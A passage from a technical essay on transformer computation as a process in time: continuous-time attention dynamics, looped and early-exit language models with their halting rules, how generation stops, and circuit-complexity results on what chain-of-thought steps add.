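The inner product ⟨*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>j</sub>*⟩ is largest when two vectors point the same way, so each token gives most weight to the tokens most similar to it. *β* sets how strongly the weights depend on similarity, *Z<sub>i</sub>* makes them add up to one, and *P<sub>i</sub>* removes any part of the movement that would take the token off the sphere.

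The smallest case has two tokens on a circle with *β* = 0, so each attends equally to itself and the other. If they start 90 degrees apart, the equation reduces the angle between them to about 40 degrees at *t* = 1 and 15 degrees at *t* = 2. Converting these times to layers requires a step size, which the equation doesn't supply.

With more tokens and at least three dimensions, almost every starting arrangement eventually collapses to a single point. A model whose tokens had all become identical would be useless for predicting text. Geshkovski and colleagues explain that the collapse has two phases. The tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge very slowly, so a network of ordinary depth would stop while several clusters remain.

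They compared this with ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that uses the same weights in all 24 of its layers. For a paragraph from Wikipedia, the tokens' vectors became more aligned with one another in later layers, and running the model for 48 layers strengthened the effect. This supports the prediction that clustering increases with depth, but it doesn't test continuity, because the extra layers made the run longer without changing the step size.

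Recent work has developed the mathematics further. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, surveys results on how fast clusters form and how the method of normalizing the vectors changes that speed. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to weights that change with depth and to masked attention, in which tokens cannot attend to later ones. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) relates the equations to models of flocking and of how opinions spread. Simulations in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) suggest that tokens may avoid complete collapse when attention is not infinitely selective.

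These results apply to actual language models only with large reservations. The central equation omits the MLPs, uses one attention head and replaces the learned attention matrices with the simplest possible ones. Rigollet analyses attention without masking, though he notes that masked attention behaves in closely related ways. A model without MLPs can't represent the first step in the claim about Apple, in which early MLPs enrich the subject's vector. Such a model may explain why vectors become more alike with depth, but not how a language model finds the owner of Beats Music.

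### What kind of variable *t* is

In these equations, *t* gives the order of the layers and, once someone chooses a step size, the distance between them, but it isn't measured in seconds. Doubling every rate of change and halving the interval gives exactly the same output. For example, *dx/dt* = −2*x* over half a unit and *dx/dt* = −*x* over a whole unit both reduce *x* to 0.368 of its starting value. No measurement of a forward pass could show which version is correct. Doubling every rate in Goldbeter's equations, however, would make the fly's predicted daily cycle last 12 hours, and timing the cycle in real flies would show that the equations were wrong.

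The mathematics is the same, and only the meaning of *t* differs. Chen and colleagues also built a model for data recorded at irregular moments, as medical records often are. In that model, *t* is the moment of each observation, so it can be measured in hours or days. When a solver replaces the layers in an image classifier, *t* is only a position along the computation. Papers on training may add another variable. Sander and colleagues write *s* for depth and keep *t* for the progress of training, so a reader has to check which process a "time" belongs to.

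Bechtel asked for dynamics because nobody could tell from a list of parts and operations whether the fly's clock would keep oscillating. Similarly, the particle equations show that tokens form clusters quickly and that the clusters merge slowly, which nobody could work out by reading a description of attention. Each term in these equations also corresponds to an operation the network performs, as each term in Goldbeter's equations corresponds to a biological operation. In these two respects, the equations share more with dynamic mechanistic explanation than its mathematics.

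A conventional forward pass lacks the feedback that made Bechtel's case for dynamics so strong. A network that shares its weights across layers, such as ALBERT, is closer, because the same parts receive their own output as input. Some networks of this kind run until the vector stops changing. Continuity also matters less than the notation suggests. Geshkovski and colleagues use continuous time for convenience and point out that their results can also be derived layer by layer. A differential equation is therefore a useful approximation of an ordinary language model, but its accuracy is unknown if nobody has put the model through a refinement test.

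If someone reports that a model's representation "moves quickly at first and then slows down", this should mean that the vector changes more per layer early in the network than later. The early layers may take just as long to run as the late ones.

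## Finding what stops the computation: fixed depth, loops and early exit

A forward pass through an ordinary language model ends after the last layer, and the designer fixes the number of layers before training. A model with 32 layers runs all 32 whether the input is "2 + 2 =" or a paragraph of tax law, and nothing in its vectors can shorten or lengthen the pass.

For the mechanists, a termination condition is a privileged state or product, so a process can stop without having one. A baker can take a cake out when a timer rings or when a skewer comes out clean. Fixed depth works like the timer, because the forward pass is certain to end but nothing checks whether the result is ready.

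The final state of a pass still has a special status because of how developers train the network. In ordinary training, only the prediction after the last layer counts towards the loss, so training adjusts every layer to improve that prediction. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) instead trained networks that run the same layers up to eight times and whose output step reads a weighted mixture of the states from all eight rounds. Training therefore never scored the eighth state by itself. When they gave the output step only that state, predictions became worse by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, nearly as large as the 0.24 gap between their smallest model, with 140 million parameters, and their largest, with 1.3 billion.

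Rabiza is therefore right to treat the softmax probabilities as the termination condition, while the number of layers is only a limit that ends the pass. The two coincide because the network is trained to have its answer ready by the last layer, though the answer may still be changing at that point.

### Loops and stacks

A network can run for a variable number of steps if it applies the same layers again and again. Let *f* be one pass through the repeated block of layers. Looping three times on an input *x* computes *f*(*f*(*f*(*x*))), and so does a stack of three blocks with identical weights. Researchers call rewriting the loop as a stack "unrolling". More generally, according to *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), *K* iterations of a block of *L* layers are equivalent to a pass through a network of *K* × *L* layers that share weights.

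One can also turn a stack into a loop. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, prove that a single wide layer, applied *L* times, can reproduce a conventional stack of *L* different layers. Each original layer gets its own part of the state. Suppose the first layer adds 1 and the second multiplies by 3, so that an input of 4 becomes 5 and then 15. The looped version keeps two numbers, both starting at 0. In every round, it sets the first number to the input plus 1, and the second to three times the first number's value from the previous round. After one round the numbers are 5 and 0, and after two they are 5 and 15. The loop gives the same answer as the stack, but its state has to hold the outputs of all the original layers, and two of the four calculations in this example are unnecessary.

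Unrolling a loop into a stack of layers leaves the dependency order unchanged, and the two can take the same clock time. A loop may still seem more like a process in time, because one part acts repeatedly instead of many parts acting once each. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs, starting from a 16-layer model. Running the 16 layers twice and running 32 distinct layers each took about twice as long per token as running the 16 layers once. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better.

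| Layers applied per token | The same 16 layers repeated | All layers distinct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| 32 | 0.804 | 0.798 |
| 48 | 0.799 | 0.789 |
| 64 | 0.795 | – |

Models with distinct layers predicted better, but the 48-layer model had 2.83 times as many parameters. Neither design is more temporal than the other, because the "same part" in a loop is the same set of weights, and on a GPU the same circuits do the arithmetic for every layer in both designs.

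A loop has feedback, as the fly's clock does, but repetition alone does not make rates part of the explanation.

Looping affects how a model's computation can be described in stages. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) checked whether attention heads in eight looped models change roles between iterations, for example by attending to the previous token in the first and to a distant fact in the third. They looked at the last layer of the loop, where the heads largely kept their roles. They also cite earlier work by Blayney and colleagues, who found that the repeated block goes through stages like those of an ordinary network in every iteration. If so, it would often be wrong to say that early iterations do one thing and later ones another, even where this is true of layers within the block.

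More importantly, the number of iterations no longer has to be part of the architecture. After each loop, the vector is back at the same place in the network, where the usual output step can read it and a program can compare it with the vector from the previous loop. The computation can therefore stop when a test is met instead of after a fixed number of loops.

### Halting values that add up

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave recurrent networks such a test. At each step *n*, an extra unit reads the network's state and produces a halting value *h<sub>n</sub>* between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first step *N* where the running total reaches a threshold just below 1:

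$$N = \min\Bigl\{n' : \sum_{n=1}^{n'} h_n \ge 1-\epsilon\Bigr\}, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n$$

Graves set *ε* to 0.01, so the threshold was 0.99. If the halting values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the running totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, and the network stops at step 3. The remainder *R* is the weight left for the last step, here 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The privileged end state is the output, a weighted average of the outputs at all three steps, with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If those outputs were 1, 2 and 4, the network would give 2.8, which it did not compute at any single step.

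Without a penalty for further computation, such a network tends to continue for as long as it can, since postponing a prediction also postpones the error. Graves therefore added a penalty to the loss, equal to *N* + *R* multiplied by a weight *τ*. In the example, *N* + *R* is 3.5. The results depend heavily on *τ*, and the right value isn't obvious. In one task, the network had to tell whether a vector contained an odd or even number of ones. Without adaptive time, its error rate was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With *τ* at 0.03 or lower, the average error was below 5%, but higher values could make the network stop before it had solved the problem.

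Graves also describes a loophole that appeared when training penalized the expected number of steps instead. The networks produced a first halting value just below the threshold, then zeros for as many steps as they needed, and finally a value high enough to stop. Nearly all the halting probability was at step 1, but the late steps still determined the output because the networks made the vectors there much larger. Halting values are therefore poor evidence of when a result was ready, unless someone also checks what each step contributed.

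The rule also works for distinct layers. In *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016), each layer of an image classifier produces a halting score. Networks with a stopping test like this normally also have a fixed limit as a backup. In this classifier, the last layer in each block has a fixed score of 1, which forces a stop. Graves also set a maximum, usually 100 steps.

PonderNet treats the halting values as probabilities. In Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, *λ<sub>n</sub>* is the probability of stopping at step *n* for a network that has not stopped yet. The probability of stopping at exactly that step is then

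$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j)$$

The same three values now mean something different.

| Step | Value | Running total in Graves's rule | Chance of stopping at this step in PonderNet | Chance of having stopped by now in PonderNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.336 | 0.776 |

Graves's rule always stops at step 3 here, while PonderNet continues to a fourth step in 22.4% of runs. PonderNet returns the prediction from the step where it stops, not an average over steps. During training, the loss at each step is weighted by *p<sub>n</sub>*, and a further term pulls these probabilities towards a preset distribution that favours early stopping.

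On the odd-or-even task, PonderNet settled at about three steps even when the preset average was ten. When Banino and colleagues trained it on vectors with up to 48 nonzero entries and tested it on vectors with 49 to 96, it used about five steps and remained almost perfectly accurate. Graves's method performed at chance on this test. But PonderNet could not solve the task when the preset average was roughly one step, so its stopping rule can also stop too soon if a designer sets that average too low.

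### Leaving an ordinary stack early

A network without loops can also stop before its last layer. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, or CALM (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), applies an output step after each layer and computes a confidence score. The model produces its token at the first layer where the score reaches a threshold. One version of the score is the difference between the two highest token probabilities. If these are 0.70 and 0.15, the score is 0.55, which meets a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.9. The other two versions are the similarity between the vectors at two successive layers and the output of a small classifier that predicts whether the final layer would give the same token.

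Schuster and colleagues included every layer's prediction in the training loss, giving later layers more weight. Without such training, an early vector may contain the answer in a form that the output step cannot decode. As with Wu and colleagues' mixtures, training determines which states can serve as end states.

Stopping early also leaves gaps in the dependency grid. If token 5 leaves an eight-layer network after layer 3, its cells for layers 4 to 8 stay empty, but later tokens that go deeper need to read from them. CALM copies the layer 3 vector into the empty cells, and each higher layer computes its own keys and values from the copy. This barely lowered the quality of news summaries. When each token exited at the first layer whose prediction matched the final layer's, the model used an average of 1.53 of its eight layers and scored 38.24 on a measure of overlap with human summaries,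 compared with 38.32 for the full network. Copying the exit layer's keys and values directly did much worse, at 23.02, because each layer computes and reads them in its own way.

The figure of 1.53 layers is a theoretical limit, since one has to run the last layer to know which earlier layer agrees with it. With realistic confidence scores, the model ran up to three times as fast. Schuster and colleagues used sample prompts to set the thresholds so that the output would, with high probability, stay within a chosen distance of the full model's output. This guarantee assumes that new prompts resemble the samples. The researchers also made the threshold stricter at the start of a text, where a wrong token can affect everything that follows.

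Later work shows why that assumption matters. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, trained a small classifier to predict whether a looped model's answer would change again, and set its thresholds to limit the loss of accuracy to one percentage point. On Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations not used in development, the classifier stopped the model early on most questions, and accuracy fell by 3.26 points.

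Confidence can be misleading on familiar material too. *LoopCD* (2026) measured the lead of a looped model's eventual token over the next candidate at each iteration. For hard tokens, this lead tended to peak around iterations 6 to 12 and then shrink, which the paper describes as temporary overconfidence. A rule that stops the loop when confidence is high is most likely to stop it during such a peak.

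### Stopping when nothing changes

An equilibrium model comes closest to having a termination condition built into its definition. Bai and colleagues define the output as a fixed point, a state that another application of the layer would leave unchanged:

$$z^* = f(z^*, x)$$

The input *x* enters at every application, so different inputs lead to different fixed points. In practice, a program stops when two successive states are close enough, which *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) writes as ‖*z<sub>n+1</sub>* − *z<sub>n</sub>*‖ < *ε*.

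The earlier chain that halves a number and adds 1 is a simple example, if the 1 counts as the input. Starting from 4, it reaches 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and 2.0625, and approaches the fixed point, 2. If the tolerance is 0.1, the program stops after the fifth step, because that step changed the number by only 0.0625. Starting from 0 also takes five steps and gives 1.9375. With an input of 3 instead of 1, the fixed point would be 6.

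The fixed point is privileged in a stronger sense than the last layer of a stack, because it depends on the function and the input but not on the number of steps. In this example it doesn't depend on the starting state either. In the differential-equation models described earlier, by contrast, the solver stops only at the end of a preset interval, even if the vector is still changing.

The intermediate steps depend on the method, as with the parallel solvers described earlier. Newton's method uses the slope of the function to estimate where the change becomes zero, and it goes from 4 to 2 in one step. Bai and colleagues use a related method and point out that their model has no "layers".

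The state may never settle. Bai and colleagues found that repeatedly applying an attention network tended to make the state oscillate around the fixed point, though their solver converged almost every time. The number of solver steps still rose gradually during training. Loosening the tolerance or capping the number of steps saved time, but accuracy fell sharply when the tolerance was too loose. The equilibrium model also took 1.76 times as long as a comparable 18-layer transformer to process text.

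A network can converge on the wrong answer, so checking that its state has settled does not show that the answer is correct.

### Looped language models

Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer in 2018. It added loops and Graves's halting rule to the transformer, and was mainly a research model. Banino and colleagues report that it took 10,161 steps to solve all 20 tasks in a question-answering set, while a transformer with PonderNet needed 1,658.

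Larger looped models followed in 2025. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), by Geiping and colleagues, introduced a 3.5-billion-parameter model later known as Huginn. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that Huginn was trained on 800 billion tokens and improved on reasoning tests when it ran for up to 50 loops, at which point it used about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. Also in 2025, Zhu and colleagues released Ouro, which runs a larger block four times. Parcae and LoopUS came out in 2026.

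The table uses the layer counts that Olszowiec and colleagues give for these models. The last column is the number of looped layers times the number of loops, plus the number of layers outside the loop.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Layers outside it | Loops in training | Unrolled depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 0 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn | 4 | 4 | 32 on average | 132 on average |
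| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 16 | 8 on average | 80 on average |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 25 | 3 | up to 20 | up to 503 |

These models also differ in how they carry the prompt. In Ouro and LoopUS, it enters once, and only the looped state carries it forward. Huginn and Parcae start from random numbers and receive the prompt again in every loop. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise four times as large as the starting state, Ouro and LoopUS produced broken or unrelated text. Noise 50 times as large changed the wording of Huginn's and Parcae's answers but did not make them produce more broken ones. Among the set-up conditions for these two models, the starting vector matters much less than the prompt.

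Geiping and colleagues stop Huginn without a trained halting unit. They end the computation for a token when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of two successive loops falls below 0.0005. Ouro's trained exit gate uses PonderNet's formula and selects the first loop where the probability of having stopped reaches a threshold. With the values from the halting table, a threshold of 0.75 would select loop 3 and one of 0.9 would select loop 4. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), Zhu and colleagues first trained the gate together with the model, then froze the model and trained the gate to predict whether one more loop would be worthwhile.

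Pagadala examined Ouro's released code and found that it computes all four loops for every token, then reads the result from the loop that the gate selected. So if the model "exits at loop 2", its answer comes from loop 2, but it still takes the time of all four loops.

### Whether more loops help

More loops helped Huginn but not every model. Olszowiec and colleagues had eight looped models predict each next token of maths problems and recorded accuracy after every loop. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0% over 16 loops, with nearly all the gain coming in the first eight to ten. Parcae gained a few points in the first loops and then levelled off.

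Ouro performed best with three or four loops, and it was trained with four. With six, the accuracy of the 1.4-billion-parameter version fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. Ouro's designers chose the limit of four, and training then made the state around that point the best one to read the output from. Nothing about the loop itself required accuracy to fall after that.

The versions of Ouro trained to write out reasoning did best after only one or two loops on most datasets. This result may mean less than it seems to, because the test measures how well a model predicts the text of a problem, not how well it solves one. But extra loops can change a correct early token to a wrong one, as an example in *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows.

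In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the second loop improved results by 0.014 bits per byte, the third by 0.005 and the fourth by 0.004. Wu and colleagues found that a small model trained for three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained for eight. Both results concern ordinary text, where most tokens are easy to predict, so they don't rule out larger gains on reasoning problems, such as the gains reported for Huginn. Each extra loop takes as much time as the one before it and, in standard implementations, requires its own entries in the key-value cache.

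### Whether harder inputs get more steps

A rule that depends on the content could spend more steps on difficult inputs, and on artificial tasks it often does. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. The models' predictions stayed uncertain for more loops when expressions had more operations. A simple confidence rule used this difference to reach 99% accuracy with about 1.5 loops on average, compared with about 3.5 when the number of loops was fixed.

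Popescu and colleagues' trained halting gates also stopped later on harder expressions, but they did worse overall. The gate had influenced how much each loop counted in training, so the early loops produced poor answers. Fitting a new gate to the same frozen model didn't help, although new gates worked well on models trained without one. A halting rule can therefore track difficulty and still perform badly when the loops it stops at produce poor answers.

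On natural text, the link to difficulty is weaker. Olszowiec and colleagues compared maths problems at five levels of difficulty. The number of times the top prediction changed during the loops differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels. The one exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where the count rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers in the problems grew from one digit to three. In six of the eight models, 76 to 89% of the answer tokens already had their final top prediction after the first loop.

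Those measurements may understate what loops could do for hard problems. A hard problem still contains many easy tokens, such as "the" and "equals", so an average over all tokens can hide a few that need more computation. Consistent with this, *RecurTrace* (2026) reports that adaptive stopping got 1,366 of 2,400 maths questions right, compared with 1,313 for the best fixed number of loops at the same average amount of computation. The gains came mostly from the questions that received more than two loops, about 65 in each training run.

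Wu and colleagues directly tested whether a halting rule gives extra loops to the tokens that benefit from them. They recorded how many loops the rule gave each token, then randomly reassigned those counts among the tokens. Prediction worsened by about 0.008 bits per byte, two-fifths of the rule's advantage over a model run for a fixed number of loops, so the rule did match loops to tokens to some extent. Most of the advantage arose because training with the rule made the model better at small numbers of loops in general. Much of that part disappeared when the fixed-loop model was given more training at those numbers.

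An average number of loops does not show on its own whether the gate responds to difficulty. In Popescu and colleagues' results for Ouro-1.4B, the gate used an average of 2.72 loops on an easier set of science questions and 2.65 on a harder one, where accuracy was 23 points lower. But they chose the gate's threshold separately for each set, so the comparison doesn't show that the gate is insensitive to difficulty.

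### Why a halting rule may save no time

Trained halting units often stop later than they need to. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops and found that its gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top prediction had stopped changing. For LoopUS, the delay was 16.6 loops. Some of this delay may be useful, since later loops still adjust the probabilities after the top token is settled. But it makes the stopping point a poor guide to when the model found its answer.

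The average number of loops a halting unit predicts can also differ greatly from the number a token runs. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the halting probabilities give an average of 3.7 loops, but 18% of the probability falls on the eighth and last loop. The running total is therefore only 82% after seven loops, so a rule that stops at 90% runs all eight. Similarly, in the models that Wu and colleagues trained on mixtures, the halting units predicted fewer than four loops on average, but tokens ran between 7.6 and 7.9.

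Changing the training to count every loop's prediction and strongly favour early stopping reduced the figure to about three. Most of this benefit disappeared when serving many users, because a server usually processes a batch of texts together and must keep looping until the slowest token is done. With 32 texts in a batch, a pass took 4.4 to 4.7 loops. In Ouro-2.6B, individual tokens could skip about a tenth of the loops without loss of quality, but batches of 32 could skip only about one percent.

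Processing one text at a time avoids the wait but brings back the gaps in the dependency grid. Wu and colleagues filled these gaps by reusing a token's last keys and values for the loops it had skipped, and their model kept almost all of its advantage. The same kind of copying failed in CALM. It may well have worked here because a looped model computes and reads keys with the same weights in every loop. This explanation may be incomplete, though, because reuse brought no clear benefit in Ouro when its tokens stopped very early.

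Even in a fair comparison, which halting rule saves more loops can depend on how one sets the thresholds. Pagadala compared Ouro's gate with the trained classifier on 8,517 questions, allowing each to lose one percentage point of accuracy. The gate saved more loops when the threshold only had to meet this limit on the development data, but the classifier saved more when the threshold also had to leave a margin for chance. Anyone reporting that one rule "stops earlier at the same accuracy" should therefore explain how they chose the threshold.

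### Ending a text

The rules so far determine when the computation for one token ends. A separate rule determines when the generated text ends, and it usually relies on a special end-of-text token in the model's vocabulary. Developers place this token after the documents or answers in the training data, so the model learns to assign it a probability as it does for any other token. When the software picks this token, it stops running the model.

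This is PonderNet's rule applied to tokens. If *λ<sub>n</sub>* is the probability of the end-of-text token at position *n*, the formula for *p<sub>n</sub>* gives the chance that the text ends exactly there. With a constant probability of 1%, texts would average 100 tokens, and about 5% would run past 300. In a real model, the probability changes with the text. It should be close to zero mid-sentence and much higher after a complete answer.

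Whether the text ends also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always picks the most probable token, it will never pick an end token with a 1% probability, because some other token always ranks higher. The model may then repeat itself indefinitely. Olszowiec and colleagues mention this risk for Parcae, which has not been trained to follow instructions and may keep repeating a request instead of answering it.

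Software therefore also sets a maximum number of tokens. This is another timer, and it can cut an answer off before its conclusion. One 500-token text may end because the model gave the end-of-text token a high probability, and another because it reached the limit. Only the first kind of ending is evidence that the answer was complete, and that evidence is limited because a model can learn to end too soon.

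Models that write out their reasoning have another stopping point, a marker that separates the reasoning from the answer. Training can influence when the model produces this marker. If developers reward correct answers and penalize length, the length penalty serves the same purpose as Graves's penalty for thinking and is just as hard to set. Developers can also use software that inserts the marker when the reasoning reaches a set limit, or that blocks the marker and adds a word such as "Wait" to make the model continue. Pagadala lists several recent methods that cut the reasoning short automatically, including SpecExit and NEAT.

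These rules can fail in the same ways as rules for loops. Reasoning can stop before the model has written a result that the answer needs, or continue long after it has. Its length can also reflect habits from training more than the difficulty of the question. To test a claim that a model "thought longer because the problem was harder", one can first check whether the model or the software chose the length. If the model chose it, one can then compare lengths on problems of known difficulty and see whether cutting the longer texts short changes the answers.

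## Counting the serial steps that chain of thought adds

A model that writes out its reasoning runs a forward pass for every token, and each pass depends on the token before it. This adds dependencies beyond those between layers. Counting them gives the serial depth of an answer, which is the length of the longest chain of computations that must run one after another.

### From 3 steps to 12

In the earlier grid of three layers and four tokens, all four tokens existed from the start, and the longest path contained 3 layer computations. Now suppose that only token 1 exists at the start and the software samples each new token from the output of layer 3 at the previous token. This adds an arrow from the top of each column to the bottom of the next, so the longest path runs through all four columns and contains 12 layer computations. Chains of arrows now connect all 66 pairs of cells, up from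 30, so the token-by-token schedule is the only one that follows the arrows.

A network with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens of reasoning performs *L*(*T* + 1) layer computations in a row before producing the first token of its answer. With 32 layers and 500 tokens, that is 16,032 computations.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in a standard transformer, only the chain of thought can carry information from later layers back to earlier ones. The key-value cache cannot do this. One token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. To pass on a large intermediate result, a model therefore has to spread it over many tokens.

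The long path exists only while the model generates the text. If someone pastes the finished reasoning into a prompt, all 500 tokens are available at once, and the model processes them in only 32 serial layer computations. The length of a text therefore doesn't show how many serial steps produced it unless one also knows who or what wrote it.

### Rearranging five cards

A small puzzle shows what the extra steps can do. Five cards lie in a row in the order A B C D E. Each instruction in a list permutes the cards' positions, and the task is to find their final order.

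| Step | Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two cards | B A C D E |
| 2 | Move the last card to the front | E B A C D |
| 3 | Swap the first two cards | B E A C D |
| 4 | Move the last card to the front | D B E A C |

A model that writes down the order after each step repeats the same small task, however long the list of instructions is. It finds the last order it wrote and the next instruction, then writes the new order. Five cards have only 120 possible orders, so a single token could represent each one.

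A model that answers immediately has to do all of this within its layers, but it can merge neighbouring instructions rather than apply them one at a time. Steps 1 and 2 together bring the fifth card to the front, leave the second where it is, and move the first, third and fourth to places three, four and five. Steps 3 and 4 merge into the same rearrangement, and doing it twice gives D B E A C. Merging in pairs takes 2 rounds for four instructions, 10 for 1,024 and 20 for about a million. The number of layers stays fixed as the number of rounds slowly grows.

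Some lists allow a shortcut. If every instruction is either "swap the first two cards" or "do nothing", it is enough to count the swaps and check whether the total is odd. With five cards and all 120 permutations, nobody knows such a shortcut, and most complexity theorists believe there is none. Five is the smallest number of cards for which no shortcut is known.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

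Complexity theorists make such claims precise with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define a circuit's size as its number of gates and its depth as the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length *n*, and study how size and depth grow with *n*. In the three classes below, size grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

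| Class | Gates | Depth for inputs of length *n* |
|---|---|---|
| AC<sup>0</sup> | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant |
| TC<sup>0</sup> | The same, plus a majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1 | Constant |
| NC<sup>1</sup> | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to log *n* |

Each class contains the one above it. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that TC<sup>0</sup> is strictly larger than AC<sup>0</sup>, but nobody knows whether NC<sup>1</sup> is strictly larger than TC<sup>0</sup>. The card puzzle is in NC<sup>1</sup> because of the merging method. It is among the hardest problems there, so if anything in NC<sup>1</sup> lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>, the card puzzle does.

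A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. One can prove this by replacing each operation in a layer with a small circuit. Attention is the hardest operation to replace because it averages up to *n* numbers, but majority gates can do this at constant depth. Each layer therefore has constant depth, and so does a stack of any fixed number of layers.

The argument depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) allows a number of bits proportional to log *n* for a text of *n* tokens, which is just enough to represent positions and compute sums over the whole text. For a text of a million tokens, 20 bits can number every position. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the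 number of bits stays constant as the text grows, the model can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup>. Unlimited precision would make the model much more powerful, but no real machine has it.

These limits apply when inputs grow without bound and the network stays the same. If the card puzzle is outside TC<sup>0</sup>, no single set of weights can solve it at every length, but a network might still solve it at any particular length. If each round of merging took three layers, a 32-layer model could in principle handle 1,024 instructions in one pass. TC<sup>0</sup> therefore doesn't explain why a model failed on a list of twenty.

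### What written steps add

The gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length *n*. The results in the table apply when precision is proportional to log *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About *n* | At least everything a finite-state machine can do, including the card puzzle |
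| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal had placed the case of log *n* tokens in a class that may be slightly larger than TC<sup>0</sup>, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report the tighter limit. The extra tokens lengthen the path but add no computational power, because the number of possible texts of log *n* tokens grows only as a power of *n*. With two possible tokens and ten places, there are 1,024. A circuit can try all of them in parallel, check for each one whether the model would have written every token in it, and keep the one that passes. The solvers that guess every layer's value use the same kind of trick. It fails for *n* written tokens because the number of candidates then grows exponentially.

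A looped network updates every position on each loop, so log *n* loops are enough to merge the card instructions in pairs, while log *n* written tokens add only a few columns to the grid. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that looped transformers can do more than chain of thought with the same logarithmic number of steps. Two computations with the same serial depth can therefore differ in power because one does more work at each step.

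For longer chains of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens. Each token records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction its head moved along the tape. The transformer has no tape, so before each new step it has to determine which symbol is under the head. It adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, then finds the most recent step when the head was there and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote.

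Attention computes averages rather than sums, so position 3 shows up as 3/6 after six steps and as 3/12 after twelve. Comparing these values directly would fail. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with one over the number of steps. The pairs (3/6, 1/6) and (3/12, 1/12) point in the same direction, so they match once the network scales them to the same length.

Li and colleagues show that a transformer with constant precision can evaluate any circuit with *T* gates by writing about *T* tokens, one for the value of each gate. This works however deep the circuit is, because the values each gate depends on are already in the text by the time the transformer computes that gate.

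These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may never produce those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses an idealized kind of attention and a slightly unusual form of normalization. Writing the tokens can also take too long. At the 770 passes per second estimated earlier for a 16-layer Llama model, writing *n*<sup>2</sup> tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens would take about 22 minutes, and writing *n*<sup>3</sup> would take about 15 days.

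### Which conclusions have proofs

The limits in the table are theorems, and so are the statements about what written steps make possible, but the claim that a transformer *needs* those steps is usually conditional. If TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>, a constant-depth circuit could solve the card puzzle at any length, and a transformer with wide enough vectors could do the same without writing anything. The claim is also conditional for arithmetic. In 2023 Feng and colleagues showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that, according to Merrill and Sabharwal, they "likely cannot solve without one".

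With constant precision, proving the gain requires no such assumption. The puzzle includes every list made up only of "swap the first two cards" and "do nothing", so solving it requires telling whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Circuits in AC<sup>0</sup> provably can't do that for long inputs. Li and colleagues' transformers can do it when they write about *n* tokens, so the written steps definitely add power here.

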